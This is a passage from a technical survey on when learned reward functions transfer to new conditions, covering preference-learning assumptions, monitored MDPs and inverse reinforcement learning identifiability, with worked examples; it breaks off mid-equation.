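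Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBridge*, used such a model in a real laboratory. They built simulated copies of their workspaces and used the simulator's contact, alignment and insertion data to label rendered images. They also annotated the main events in a small set of real recordings. They then kept the trained reward model fixed while a robot practiced five tasks and a person corrected the robot when necessary.

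The reward calculation includes a record of earlier events, which can supply information that the latest image does not show. For instance, when the robot loads a centrifuge tube, it is rewarded for moving toward the holder only after it has grasped the tube securely.

The robot succeeded in 98% of its final attempts, after at most 25 minutes of practice per task. This was partly because it started with a policy trained in simulation. Without that policy, it succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 44% for a similar method that received feedback only on the final outcome. This is good evidence that the learned intermediate rewards helped in these workspaces. However, each rate is based on ten attempts per task, and the researchers measured the reward model's accuracy only on successful recordings, so the accuracy figures don't show how often the model would overrate a failure.

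*Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) uses privileged rewards more cautiously. In a driving simulator, a teacher learns to predict how its environment will develop, partly from a detailed reward that the simulator computes. A student takes over these predictions but learns to drive from the simpler task reward, so that it does not inherit biases in the detailed one. The student still needs the task reward, so this method would not work where nobody can measure that reward.

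### Adapting without any reward

A deployed robot can also continue training with no reward at all. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) uses self-supervision, in which the training labels come from the robot's recordings. For example, a network can learn to identify the robot's action from the images before and after it, with the recorded actions as labels. If the network shares its image-processing layers with the policy, this training can adjust those layers to new lighting or a new camera angle.

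Hansen and colleagues report that their method significantly improved performance in several simulated environments and on real robots, without assuming in advance what would change. It might therefore help a door-opening robot whose camera has moved.

Training of this kind could not correct the score of 0.8 for the opaque cups, because it depends only on images and actions. Two homes that produce the same recordings lead to the same updates, even if one family wants full cups and the other wants them half full. The robot may recognize cups more reliably after adapting, but it will still serve them according to the goal it learned in the lab.

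## When labeled data can determine rewards elsewhere

Labels from one set of conditions determine rewards in another only if something links the two. A simplified version of the plant-watering robot problem in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) shows why. In a lab, the robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and 0 for skipping any pot. In a home, it also finds cacti, which the lab did not have. Watering a cactus might earn 1 or −1, and the lab labels fit both possibilities equally well.

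### Why some rewards cannot be learned

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the general result for classifiers, and the same argument works for rewards. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that never occur in the labeled conditions but make up a share $q$ of the inputs in the new ones. Take two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, that are equal outside $A$ and different everywhere in $A$.

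- All the labels come from inputs outside $A$, so they are the same whether the true reward is $R_1$ or $R_2$. Unlabeled recordings are the same too, because they contain no rewards.
- A learner's output depends only on its data and perhaps on chance. It is therefore equally likely to produce any given reward model in both cases.
- No reward model can equal both $R_1$ and $R_2$ on $A$, so no learner can be reliably right about both.

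The number of labels plays no part in this argument, so collecting more of them in the lab does not help.

The error can reduce the robot's reward. Suppose it waters a cactus with probability $p$, and skipping a cactus earns 0. If watering earns 1, the best policy always waters, and the robot loses $1-p$ on average. If watering earns −1, the best policy always skips, and the robot loses $p$ on average. These losses add up to 1, so one of them is at least 0.5. If 20% of the pots hold cacti, the robot loses at least 0.1 per pot under one of the two reward functions. More generally, if a fraction $q$ of decisions involve an unfamiliar action that could earn $g$ more or $g$ less than a known alternative, the average loss under one of the possibilities is at least $qg/2$ per decision.

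The proof works because the reward on $A$ can be anything. Researchers can avoid its conclusion only by ruling out some reward functions before they look at the data.

### Conditions for learning from comparisons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out such assumptions for language models. They treat the prediction of preferences as a causal question: which answer would people choose if someone showed them prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $y'$? Let $L(x;y,y')$ be 1 if a person would choose $y$ and 0 if the person would choose $y'$. Everyone has a potential choice for every comparison, but researchers observe only the choices people actually make. Three conditions allow them to predict the rest:

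- **Consistency.** The recorded choice $L$ is the one the person would make for the texts shown.
- **No unobserved confounding.** The comparison a person sees is independent of the choices that person would make.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of a prompt and two answers has a nonzero probability of appearing.

Let $X$, $Y$ and $Y'$ be the prompt and answers that a rater happens to see. Then

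$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')\mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y'] = \mathbb{E}[L\mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y'].$$

The first step holds because there is no confounding, and the second because of consistency. Positivity ensures that the comparison can occur in the data. The last expression is the share of raters who chose $y$, which researchers can estimate. Call it $P$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is

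$$r(x,y)-r(x,y') = \sigma^{-1}(P) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If 75% of raters choose $y$, its reward is higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

Even when all three conditions hold, comparisons reveal only these differences, not the rewards themselves. This matters for an agent that chooses between situations. If people compare folded shirts only with other folded shirts, and washed plates only with other washed plates, their choices can determine which shirts and plates are better, but not whether a robot should spend its time on laundry or dishes.

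Confounding can reverse the sign of a reward difference. Suppose medical experts ask more specialized questions and prefer more technical answers, choosing the technical answer 80% of the time, while other people choose it 30% of the time. If experts write 90% of the specialized prompts and each prompt's writer rates the answers, the technical answer wins 75% of those comparisons, and the estimated reward difference is +1.10. If only 10% of the general public are experts, the public would choose the technical answer 35% of the time, for a reward difference of −0.62.

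Developers could avoid this error by assigning prompts to raters at random. They could also record who is an expert and apply the three conditions within each group, but some non-experts must rate specialized prompts, because otherwise the 30% never appears in the data.

### From texts to features

Positivity cannot hold in any useful sense for raw text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ sequences of 100 words. No dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of them, and often only one person rates a given comparison.

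Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace positivity with two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency means the reward depends on the text only through certain features, such as the type of task, the length of the answer and whether it is correct. Latent positivity means every combination of those features, for the prompt and both answers, has a nonzero probability of appearing. Under these assumptions, researchers can predict the choice between two new answers from earlier choices between answers with the same features, even if the new text is entirely unfamiliar.

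Nobody gives the reward model a list of the relevant features, so it has to learn them from the text. For example, it may learn to rely on length when people care about completeness, because complete answers are usually longer.

If two features always occur together, the labels cannot separate their effects. Suppose the reward is $\alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha)z_2$, where $z_1$ is a score for truthfulness and $z_2$ a score for following instructions. If the two scores are equal for every labeled answer, the reward for each answer is that shared score, whatever $\alpha$ is. But if one new answer scores 5 for truthfulness and 1 for following instructions, and another scores 1 and 5, their rewards are 2 and 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.25, and 4 and 2 when $\alpha$ is 0.75. Both values of $\alpha$ fit the labels perfectly, so this is another case of the impossibility result.

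The problem is milder when the correlation is strong but imperfect, though only comparisons in which the features rank the answers in opposite orders help much to determine $\alpha$. If the differences in the two scores are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the share of such comparisons is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and used the resulting reward to label comparisons. They built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each, with different correlations between the two qualities. The reward models received a numerical representation of each text from the language model Llama-3-8B, but not the quality scores. They tested the models on new comparisons with the same correlation as in training, and on comparisons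 where the two qualities favored different answers.

| Correlation in training | Share of conflicting comparisons, from the formula | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on conflicting comparisons but by only 1.7 points on comparisons like those in training. A developer who tested only in the labeled conditions would hardly notice the problem. The correlation accounts for only part of the gap between the two tests, which was already 4.8 points when the correlation was zero. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so a reward model trained on that dataset without adjustment might have a similar problem. More data could help, because the training sets still contained some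 conflicting comparisons.

Their other case study concerned confounding, using the simulated raters who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers created six training sets and varied how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% of the time, which is random, to 100%. They compared three designs:

- a basic model that received the objective as an extra input
- a model that learned one set of text features and used a separate output for each objective
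- a version of the two-output model with an added penalty if its features revealed the objective

All three designs were more accurate on mismatched prompts when the training data contained more mismatches. Separate outputs improved on the basic model, and the penalty helped further, especially when mismatches were rare. But without any mismatches to provide overlap, no design did much better than chance.

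These models were also given each rater's objective, which developers usually don't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking raters to explain their choices and generating pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. For example, a truthful answer that ignores the instructions may be rare in ordinary data, but developers can write one and have people rate it. The researchers also note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that weaker conditions may be enough when the data comes from several environments.

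### Rewards hidden by a monitor

An agent that acts over time can sometimes choose actions that reveal a reward. Monitored MDPs describe this situation by adding a monitor, such as a supervisor or a set of sensors, to an ordinary MDP. Each step works as follows:

- The environment produces a reward $r^E$ for the agent's state and action, whether or not the agent can see it.
- The monitor shows the agent either a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means that the reward is not visible. The result can depend on the monitor's own state, such as whether the supervisor is home, and on the agent's actions, such as asking for feedback.
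- The agent may also receive a monitor reward $r^M$, for example a penalty for taking up the supervisor's time.

The agent's goal is to maximize the discounted total of $r^E + r^M$, including any $r^E$ it never sees, so it should not treat $\bot$ as zero.

Two reward functions are indistinguishable if the agent would have the same chance of making any given observations under both, no matter how it acted. Mohammedalamen and Bowling use this idea to classify monitored MDPs.

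- **Solvable:** at least one policy is optimal for every indistinguishable reward function. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin or a large one that takes more steps to reach. It sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button, and it pays a penalty while monitoring is on. The agent can learn the best policy because the button makes both rewards visible.
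- **Unsolvable:** no policy is optimal for every indistinguishable reward function. The robot that never sees the reward for watering a cactus is in this position, although it can still learn to water the other plants.
- **Hopeless:** every policy is optimal for some indistinguishable reward function. This would be the robot's situation if nobody ever rated any of its actions.

An agent with a poor strategy can fail even when the problem is solvable. If it assumes that unseen rewards are as high as possible, it expects the same reward from both coins and takes the small one because it is closer. It never presses the button because doing so seems to waste time.

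A hidden reward doesn't always make a problem unsolvable. Suppose the robot can water one pot per day, a dry plant is always available for a reward of 1, and no reward can be higher than 1. Watering the dry plant is then optimal whatever a cactus is worth. Kazemipour and colleagues use "unsolvable" more loosely, for any problem in which at least one reward is never observable.

The simplest reward model for a monitored MDP is a table. For each environment state and action, it stores the average of the rewards the agent has seen, and the agent uses that average whenever the monitor returns $\bot$. Mohammedalamen and Bowling list four conditions under which an agent with such a table is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy:

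- There is a finite or countably infinite number of states and actions.
- With unlimited exploration, the agent can visit every combination of environment and monitor states infinitely often.
- The agent has a nonzero chance of seeing the reward for every environment state and action.
- The monitor is truthful, so it shows either the true reward or $\bot$.

Under these conditions, each average approaches the true expected reward. The condition that every reward must have some chance of being seen is positivity again, applied to each entry in the table. The table leaves out the monitor's state, on the assumption that the monitor affects what the agent sees but not what an action is worth. Under that assumption, an average from days when the supervisor was home can be used on days when the supervisor is away.

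### What function approximation adds

A table of rewards has no estimate for a state and action whose reward the agent has never seen. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula or neural network that gives an estimate for every input. But many functions can fit the same labels, and which one is learned depends on the features and the training method.

A small calculation shows how. Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe the floor to their robot as (0, 0, 0), a plant as (1, 1, 0) and a cactus as (0, 1, 1). Suppose the reward model for watering is linear:

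$$\hat{R} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3.$$

The robot has learned that watering the floor earns −0.2 and watering a dry plant earns 1. The label for the floor requires $b=-0.2$, and the label for the plant then requires $w_1+w_2=1.2$. No label restricts $w_3$ or the split between $w_1$ and $w_2$.

| $w_1, w_2, w_3$ | Floor | Plant | Cactus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.1, 0.1, −0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.7 |

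Gradient descent, the standard training method, produces weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 if it starts from zero. The robot would then water cacti, because the predicted reward of 0.4 is higher than the 0 it earns for skipping. Suppose the engineers had instead used a separate feature for each kind of plant, so that an ordinary plant was (1, 0) and a cactus (0, 1). The same training method would predict −0.2 for a cactus, and the robot would skip it. The labels are the same in both cases, so the robot behaves differently only because the engineers chose different features.

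Neural networks also extrapolate in one of many possible ways, but which one is harder to predict. According to Mohammedalamen and Bowling, success depends on how the state is represented, how well the network generalizes and how regular the rewards are. In their simulations, a network's extrapolation led to near-optimal behavior in one formally unsolvable problem and to the wrong behavior in another.

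The success is consistent with the impossibility result, because if the hidden rewards had been reversed, the agent would have received the same data, behaved the same way, and failed. The network's architecture and features amount to an assumption that rewards in the new conditions follow a certain pattern. Engineers may have good reasons for this assumption, such as knowing that plants need water on both sides of a room, but those reasons do not come from the labels. Inverse RL also narrows the possibilities by assuming something, namely that the observed behavior was good.

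### Acting when the reward remains unknown

If no assumption seems safe, the agent can decline to decide. Zhao describes models that detect unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person or a safer fallback. Suppose the robot can ask the owner about a cactus and loses 0.3 by asking. That loss is the same whichever reward function is true, while any way of guessing loses at least 0.5 under one of them. The answer is also a label from the new conditions, so the robot need not ask about every cactus if they all earn the same reward.

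To abstain, the robot has to recognize that a cactus is unfamiliar. A single reward model may output 0.4 without indicating how uncertain that prediction is. Mohammedalamen and Bowling train an ensemble, a group of reward models with different random starting weights, and measure uncertainty by the variance of their predictions. In the linear example, models with different starting weights could predict 0.4 and −0.7 for the cactus, although every model would predict 1 for a plant. Neither abstention nor an ensemble helps when familiar inputs earn different rewards, as with the opaque cups.

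Another response is to plan for the worst reward function that fits the data, like the agent that avoided a possible snake. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the agent cannot rule out, and $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $R$, the agent chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ J_R(\pi).$$

Watering the cactus could earn −1 at worst, so the robot skips it and is sure to earn 0, but it misses out on 1 if the cactus did need water. Tossing a coin would leave the robot an average of 0.5 below the best choice in both cases, but it would earn −0.5 on average if watering is harmful. Worst-case planning makes sense when avoiding harm matters more than taking opportunities, but in a home full of unfamiliar objects, it could leave the robot with almost nothing to do.

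Pessimism can also keep an agent from learning rewards it could observe, because a pessimistic agent avoids every action whose reward it has not yet seen. Kazemipour and colleagues solve this by having the agent seek out unseen rewards in some episodes. In the others, it assumes the lowest possible value for any reward still unseen and acts on its current estimates. They prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is close to the best worst-case policy at all but a limited number of time steps. Their bound on that number is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ now stands for the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If a supervisor answers 5% of requests instead of all of them, the bound is 20 times as large.

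Mohammedalamen and Bowling use a less extreme form of caution. Their method repeatedly draws $N$ reward models from an ensemble and improves the policy according to the average of the $k$ worst. Suppose seven of ten models predict 0.4 for watering a cactus and three predict −0.7. A robot that used the average of all ten, 0.07, would water the cactus, but a cautious robot that used the average of the worst five, −0.26, would not. Both would still water ordinary plants, on which the models agree. This method protects the robot only against possibilities that appear in the ensemble, so it would not help if all ten models made the same mistake.

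A learner can also test the new conditions as a whole before making predictions in them, which Zhao calls testable learning with distribution shift. The learner receives labeled data from the old conditions and unlabeled data from the new ones, and must either produce a predictor with low error in the new conditions or reject the new sample. To be useful, it should accept samples that resemble the labeled data.

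The learner could test a new sample by searching for two rules that both fit the labels but disagree on many of the new inputs. Suppose each rule determines whether a robot waters a pot, and the rules that fit the lab data disagree only about cacti. The learner could reject a sample that is 20% cacti but accept one that is 1% cacti, because any rule that fits the labels would be wrong on at most 1% of it. This guarantee requires that the correct rule is among those the learner considers and is the same in both conditions. If the robot learned in the lab to water ordinary plants but its new owner wants them kept dry, the sample with 1% cacti will still pass the test and the robot will water the ordinary plants.

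## When a reward inferred from behavior carries over to new dynamics

Inverse RL infers a reward function from the behavior of an expert, which can be a person or another agent. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior in one environment but lead to different behavior in another. The theory below, like Finn and colleagues' definition, assumes that the true reward function stays the same when the dynamics change.

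### Why behavior leaves the reward ambiguous

A reward of zero for everything would explain any behavior, because every policy would then be optimal. To exclude such answers, researchers usually assume that the expert also gains something from varying their actions. The expert then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big], \qquad H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s).$$

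The entropy $H$ is largest when all actions are equally likely, and $\lambda>0$ sets its weight. This objective has exactly one optimal policy, which favors better actions but gives every action some probability. A reward of zero now explains only an expert who chooses actions uniformly at random.

Much ambiguity remains, because of a transformation called potential shaping. It takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

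$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole attempt, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) traces this result to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

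Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a theorem by Cao and colleagues that shows how large the ambiguity is. Take an expert policy $\pi$, choose any number $V(s)$ for each state, and define

$$R_V(s,a) = \lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s'),$$

where $P$ is the environment's dynamics. This reward explains the policy, whatever the chosen numbers are:

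- Suppose $V(s)$ is the value of each state, meaning the best total the agent can expect from there. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so $Q(s,a) = \lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$.
- The optimal policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$, which is $\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{V(s)/\lambda}$. The last factor is the same for every action in a state, so the optimal policy is $\pi$.
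- The value of a state under this objective is $\lambda\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. This equals $V(s)$ because the probabilities in $\pi$ add up to 1, so the starting assumption was correct.

With 100 states, 100 numbers can be chosen freely. Changing them is a form of potential shaping, and more recordings of the same expert in the same environment cannot determine them.

### Two rewards in a mirror-image home

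Suppose a home has a kitchen and a hall. Going right always takes a robot to the kitchen, or keeps it there, and going left does the same for the hall. The true reward is 1 for each step that begins in the kitchen and 0 for each step in the hall. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, the expert goes right 71% of the time from either room. These two rewards explain that policy:

| Chosen values $V$ | Kitchen, right | Kitchen, left | Hall, right | Hall, left |
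|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.41 for kitchen, 12.41 for hall | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 for both rooms | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −1.24 |

The top row is the true reward. The bottom row is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so it rewards the robot for copying the expert.

In a mirror-image home, left leads to the kitchen. If the robot trains there on the true reward, it goes left 71% of the time. If it trains on the other reward, it still goes right 71% of the time and reaches the kitchen on only 29% of its steps, which is no better than if it had kept its old policy.

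An engineer could tell which row was right by measuring the reward in both rooms, or by seeing an expert go left in the mirror-image home. Behavior in the original home alone isn't enough to tell.

### Learning from several experts

Rolland and colleagues work out when two such experts are enough. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward with one unknown value per state. Both formulas must give the same reward for every state and action, which produces a system of linear equations with $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknowns, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. One unknown always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes no policy. The equations therefore identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

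$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}|-1.$$

Here $P^k_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in expert $k$'s environment, $\gamma_k$ is that expert's discount factor, and the rank is the number of independent equations. For the original home and its mirror image, the rank is 3, as required. If the two homes are identical and the discount factors are equal, the rank is only 2, so the second expert adds no information.

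Two experts in the same home can also be enough if they discount future rewards differently. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the required value. But real environments are less random, and engineers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities. Small errors in those estimates can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a stricter test that allows for such errors.

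The reward can't be identified from any number of experts if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Suppose one reward function gives a robot an extra 5 points for every step on a rainy day. The robot can't make it rain, so the extra points don't affect its behavior in any home, and observing experts can't show whether the reward includes them.

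This ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot can't control the variable. Rolland and colleagues also ask when every reward that explains two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment. An expert in the third environment would add new equations and $|\mathcal{S}|$ unknown values. Transfer is guaranteed exactly when these equations would determine those values without revealing anything more about the reward. Engineers can check this condition by comparing matrix ranks.

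In a grid with random wind and 400 states, four experts who had experienced different wind patterns were enough for transfer to new patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous. A second test used a model of a company's investment decisions in which productivity changes on its own. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but any reward that fit the experts' behavior still transferred to an environment with much larger productivity shocks. The reward could be recovered exactly under the assumption that it was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities.

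### The condition for exact transfer

The investment example concerns one new environment. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) require every reward that explains the expert to give the right policy under all dynamics close to the original ones and under any limits on the agent's behavior. They prove that, for objectives such as the entropy-regularized one, this requirement can be met if and only if the expert's behavior identifies the reward up to a constant.

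The proof that nothing weaker is enough shows that there are always two new sets of dynamics, as close to the original as one likes, to which only the true reward plus a constant transfers. A single expert can't meet this condition when there is more than one state and the reward function is unrestricted.

Safety rules make the reward harder to identify. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a slow route worth 0 and a fast route worth 2, again with $\lambda=1$. It would take the fast route 88% of the time, but a rule caps this at 75%, so it takes the fast route exactly 75% of the time. An engineer who overlooks the rule infers that the fast route is better by $\ln 3$ (about 1.10), but any larger difference would produce the same behavior under the rule. If the engineer later removes the rule, a robot trained on the inferred reward will still take the fast route only 75% of the time.

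Other assumptions about the expert can create a similar problem. If an expert never takes some action, that action's reward could be arbitrarily low. The entropy term avoids this by giving every action some probability, but rewards remain unknown in states the expert never reaches. For example, if the expert never encounters a cactus, its behavior doesn't reveal the reward for watering one.

### Why nearly optimal experts are not enough

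These results assume that researchers know the expert's policy exactly. With a limited number of recordings, they can only find a reward under which the expert is nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which such a reward is the exact opposite of the true one.

There are two states and two actions, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The table gives the probability that the next state is state 0.

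| Environment | State 0, action 0 | State 0, action 1 | State 1, either action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Second expert | 25% + $\beta$ | 25% | 25% |
| New environment | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's formula for the new environment swaps the states relative to this table, but only the table's version gives the paper's numerical result.

In the first expert's environment, actions make no difference, so the expert chooses at random. Both the true reward $R$ and its negative $-R$ explain this behavior. Potential shaping with $\Phi=-4.5$ in state 0 and $-6.5$ in state 1 changes $-R$ into $R$, because it adds an average of 0 in state 0 and 2 in state 1.

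The second expert's actions have a small effect. If $\beta$ is 1 percentage point, an expert who wants to reach state 1 chooses action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, while the best policy under $-R$ would choose it about 50.2% of the time. The rank condition holds for any positive $\beta$, so knowing both policies exactly would rule out $-R$. But by Hoeffding's inequality, it would take roughly 360,000 recorded choices in state 0 to guarantee 95% confidence in telling these percentages apart.

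In the new environment, an agent that reaches state 1 stays there forever. From state 0, an agent trained on the true reward moves to state 1 with probability 79% at each step, while an agent trained on $-R$ does so with probability 4%. Averaged over both starting states, the $-R$ agent's discounted total under the true objective is 4.81 lower than the best possible total of about 16.2.

The two experts' environments look very different, since one usually leads to state 0 and the other to state 1. But the experts' behavior provides almost the same information about the reward, because actions have little or no effect in either environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore compare environments by their sets of possible shaping terms. They measure the difference with an angle, $\theta_2$, which is zero when the rank condition fails and close to zero when it barely holds. If both experts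 are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

So it helps to learn a reward from experts whose environments differ a lot in this sense. A reward learned from one expert can also transfer approximately, but only if the new environment is similar to the old one. The two-expert bound can be far too large to be useful. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=1$ and rewards between −1 and 1, two of the factors in its explicit form multiply to about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that this is a worst case and that they don't know whether the bound is tight.

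Their experiments support the general pattern. They learned rewards from two experts in a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, then tested those rewards with a south wind and with no wind but rearranged controls. Transfer improved as stronger winds increased the angle between the experts' environments.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. In the two-room example, this rules out the reward for copying the expert, and a single expert is enough to identify the true reward up to a constant.

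Fu and colleagues use this assumption in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. Their algorithm trains a policy and a classifier against each other:

- The policy acts in the original environment, and the algorithm records its steps.
- The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's. It estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as
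$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$
- The policy trains on the reward $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, which equals $f(s,a,s')-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. This favors steps that look like the expert's.
- The cycle repeats, ideally until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart.

Engineers then keep $g$ as the reward and discard $h$, which is meant to absorb the shaping. Without the restricted form, the ideal $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which is the reward that failed in the mirror-image home.

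The theorems describe which rewards fit a known policy in a finite set of states. They don't show which reward a neural network will learn from limited data, so Fu and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130 on average over five runs. That was far above the −59 scored by a policy copied from the original robot, but less than half the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward.

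The state-only assumption can also hurt performance. In an imitation test where the environment did not change, AIRL scored 1,839 on a running task with an unrestricted reward but only 892 with a state-only one.

Fu and colleagues give a proof that a state-only reward is disentangled under all dynamics if every pair of states is linked, directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach both from some state in one step. The result is correct when each action has only one possible outcome, but the proof fails when outcomes are random. In the environment of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's first expert, the two states are linked because the agent can reach both from either one, yet $R$ and $-R$ are both state-only rewards that explain the expert. For the result to hold, different actions must lead to sufficiently different distributions over the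 next state. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this, and that environment fails it.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different test. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the expert's policy, averaged over actions. They argue that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, the learned reward transfers if and only if $\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|\mathcal{S}|-1$, and that large random environments almost always satisfy this condition. They therefore attribute AIRL's poor transfer in some studies to the reinforcement learning algorithms used with it. They report better transfer when PPO trains the policy in the original environment and SAC trains it in the new one.

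The proposed test is too weak to guarantee transfer. For the first expert's environment,

$$P-I=\begin{pmatrix}-0.25&0.25\\0.75&-0.75\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, so it passes although $R$ and $-R$ both fit. Averaging over actions discards the very differences that could identify the reward. Any finite environment in which the expert can eventually get from every state to every other state will pass. The choice of algorithm may still affect transfer, but this test can't show that the reward was identifiable in the first place.

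### Rewards that depend on the outcome, and mistaken assumptions about the expert

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also consider rewards that depend on the next state, and show that this dependence adds ambiguity that earlier analyses missed.

Suppose a robot throws a ball at a basket and succeeds 75% of the time. Its behavior depends only on the average reward for throwing, so it would behave the same way if a success earned 0 and a miss earned 4, or if a success earned 2 and a miss earned −2, because both average 1. In a windier place where only half the throws succeed, the averages become 2 and 0. Other pairs of rewards could keep the old average at 1 and make the new average any number. Observing the robot in the original conditions therefore can't determine whether throwing is worthwhile in the wind, unless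 engineers know more about how the reward depends on the result.

Skalse and Abate also study misspecification, which occurs when an algorithm is based on wrong assumptions about how the expert's behavior relates to the reward. They derive exact conditions for how far an expert can depart from standard models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. People depart from these models in many ways. For example, most inverse RL assumes that people discount the future by a constant factor per step, but psychological studies suggest that people's discount rates change with the length of the delay.

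Even a wrong discount factor can lead to bad decisions in new conditions. In the two-room home, suppose an engineer knows that the reward depends only on the room but assumes that the expert's discount factor is 0.45 instead of 0.9. The engineer will infer that the kitchen gives 2 points more per step than the hall, when the true difference is 1. In the original home, this error only makes the robot go to the kitchen more often. But in a new home where the robot loses 1.2 points for going right, a robot that uses the correct discount factor and the inferred reward will go right 65% of the time. With the true reward, it would go right only 43% of the time, because being in the kitchen no longer makes up for the lost points.

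## What reweighting and feature matching can guarantee

Inverse RL fills in missing rewards by assuming that some observed behavior was good. Engineers can instead keep reward regression and use the unlabeled data only to see which inputs occur in the new conditions. They can then weight labeled examples that resemble those inputs more heavily, or train the reward model on features that have similar distributions in both sets of conditions. Most of the theory is about predictors in general, but it also applies to reward models.

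### Reweighting the labeled examples

Let $f(x)$ be the reward model's prediction and $\ell(f(x),r)$ its loss, such as the squared error. The engineer wants a low average loss in the new conditions but has no labels there. The importance weight of an input is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{labeled}}(x)}.$$

An input that makes up 2% of the labeled data and 10% of the new data has a weight of 5. Kimura and Hino show what happens when the engineer multiplies each labeled example's loss by its weight:

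$$\begin{aligned}
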